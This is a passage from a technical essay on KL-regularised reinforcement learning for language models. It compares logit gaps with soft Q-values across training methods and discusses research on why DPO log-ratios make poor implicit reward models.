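The same errors appear in the logits of trained models. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the gap between the logits of A and B should equal the gap between their soft Q-values. The table compares these gaps for π*, the two stationary points from the section on later KL costs, and Controlled Decoding.

| Method | Logit gap at the start | Logit gap after a first A | Probability of AA |
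|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum (π*) | 1.609 | 2.197 | 0.750 |
| Local reverse-KL gradient | 1.978 | 2.197 | 0.791 |
| k3 per token in the loss | 1.353 | 1.529 | 0.653 |
| Expected-reward decoding | 1.099 | 2.197 | 0.675 |

**Local reverse-KL gradient.** The gap of 1.978 is the expected reward after a first A. It leaves out the later KL of 0.368, so the logits overstate the value of any token whose reward depends on later moving far from the reference.

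**With k3 in the loss**, two errors partly cancel at the first token. The forward-KL penalty gives odds of λ/(λ − R), where R is the expected reward after a first A and λ is the normalising constant. These odds grow more slowly than exp(R) here. With the correct soft value of 1.609 in place of R, the gap would be 1.254. Leaving out the later KL raises R to 1.806 and the gap to 1.353. At the second token after a first A, there is no later KL to omit, so only the forward-KL error remains, and the gap is 1.529 instead of 2.197.

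**Expected-reward decoding.** The gap of 1.099 is the average reward under the reference model. It is 0.511 too small because the reference model generates the rewarded second token only half the time.

All four methods agree in this example that A is the better first token, but they can disagree in other cases. In the example with 1,000 second tokens, if B earns 5, the true gap between A and B is −1.86, but the local gradient produces a gap of 4.57, which wrongly ranks A above B.

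### Half-trained policies

Even a method with the right optimum gives misleading logits if training stops early. Before the optimum, a policy's own soft Q-values have to be distinguished from the optimal ones. Both measure reward minus KL, but they differ in whether that policy or π* writes the rest of the response.

Suppose training in the running example has raised the probability of a first A to 2/3 and of a second A after it to 3/4, while the choice after a first B is still even. After a first A, this policy's expected reward is 0.75·ln 9 ≈ 1.648 and its KL penalty is 0.131, so its own soft Q-value gap is 1.517. The optimal gap is 1.609. The gap between the first-token logits is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which matches neither value.

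The mismatch is what drives training. Let θ be the logit gap at the start and p the probability of a first A. The exact gradient of J is

p(1 − p) · [ Q_π(A) − Q_π(B) − β·θ ]

where Q_π is the policy's own soft Q-value. Here it is (2/9)(1.517 − 0.693) ≈ 0.183, so θ keeps rising. At the reference model, where training begins, θ is zero although the policy's own Q-values already differ by 1.099. So the logits lag behind the Q-values until training has finished.

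*Advantage Matching* proves that a policy's β-scaled log-ratios equal its own soft advantages at every prefix if and only if the policy is optimal. For text, one can prove this by working backwards from the last token. The Q-value of a last token is its reward, so a match there makes the last-token distributions optimal. The policy's own Q-values one token earlier then equal the optimal ones, and the argument repeats. The paper's training loss is the squared difference between the scaled log-ratio and the advantage, with the advantage held constant. On samples from the current policy, the gradient of this loss is exactly −∇J, so the method follows an ordinary policy gradient toward the point where logits and Q-values agree.

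### Log-ratios as rewards

Under π*, β times the log-ratio of a response equals its reward minus a constant for the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt that deserve the same reward should therefore have the same log-ratio, whatever their wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reworded responses.

They compared two kinds of reward model that share the same starting network, preference data and loss. An explicit reward model computes its score by applying an added linear layer to the network's hidden representation of the response. An implicit reward model uses β times the log-ratio as its score. In the simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four handwritten answers expressed agreement, which was labeled as preferred in the training data, and four expressed disagreement.

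| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded answers, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Reworded answers, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

These figures are averages over four small models and three random seeds. Guessing would score 50%, so the implicit models systematically reversed the preference when the answers were reworded.

Razin and colleagues trace the failure to how each score changes during training. The explicit score of a new answer rises if its hidden representation resembles those of preferred answers, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. The implicit score also depends on the specific tokens in the answer. Softmax probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of one way of saying yes can lower the probability of another.

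A failure to generalise can be proved in the simple case where answers are one token long and only the output layer learns. The loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities at the same prefix, so the softmax normaliser cancels. Training changes only the parameters for the two tokens being compared, so the model learns nothing about how to rank tokens outside the training data, and its accuracy on them stays at 50%.

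The pattern was milder in realistic settings. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat preferences. The explicit models more often had the higher accuracy, both on ordinary test responses and on paraphrases and French or Spanish translations of them. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new domains for both kinds of model.

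#### Replies in defence of log-ratios

An implicit reward model can rank answers correctly even when it can't generate them, because log-ratios measure relative changes in probability. Razin and colleagues therefore reject the popular argument that log-ratios must be inaccurate wherever generating an answer is harder than checking it, since the model must learn to do both. If the reference model finds a right answer once in 10¹² attempts, multiplying that probability by 150 raises the log-ratio by about 5 but still leaves the answer practically impossible to generate. They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once. The implicit model classified 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, yet it failed to generate a single correct cycle.

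Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO models do well at ranking answers to reasoning problems on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. A defender can also note that the paraphrase failures do not contradict the theory, which describes the optimum and does not predict what a network learns from a few examples. This defends the equation but does not justify reading Q-values from a trained model.

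*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) continues this practice. Its main experiments use the log-ratios of a DPO model as token-level advantages, on the grounds that they fit the usual statistical model of preferences and that earlier work used them widely. Even if the DPO model were optimal, the log-ratios would be the optimal policy's advantages, which could differ from those of the policy being trained, as in the half-trained example.

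Comparing tokens at different prefixes requires a further correction. In the running example, the responses AB and BB both get no reward, but the log-ratios of their second tokens are −1.609 and 0, because the prefixes A and B have different soft values. *TokenRatio* (2026), a method for training on preferences between tokens, adds a small network that estimates this correction from the prefixes alone.

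#### Comparing logits with rollouts

A more direct test would compare log-ratios with values measured from rollouts, which are completions sampled from a chosen prefix. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) comes close to this test. It estimates a token's value by forcing the model to write that token, sampling completions, and comparing their rewards with the rewards of completions that follow alternative tokens. When the experimenters repeatedly applied GRPO updates to one batch, the average value gap between the tokens that training boosted and those it suppressed grew with every update. This suggests that GRPO can find valuable tokens even though it gives every token in a response the same advantage. The result does not show that the size of a logit gap matches the size of a value gap, and the measured values leave out the KL penalty.

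For right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, the theory predicts that the difference between two tokens' log-ratios at the same prefix equals the log of the ratio of the reference model's success rates after them. If the reference model reaches a right answer 20% of the time after one token and 5% after the other, the log-ratios should differ by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Rollouts could check this, but they must come from the reference model, because the trained policy's success rates are a different quantity.
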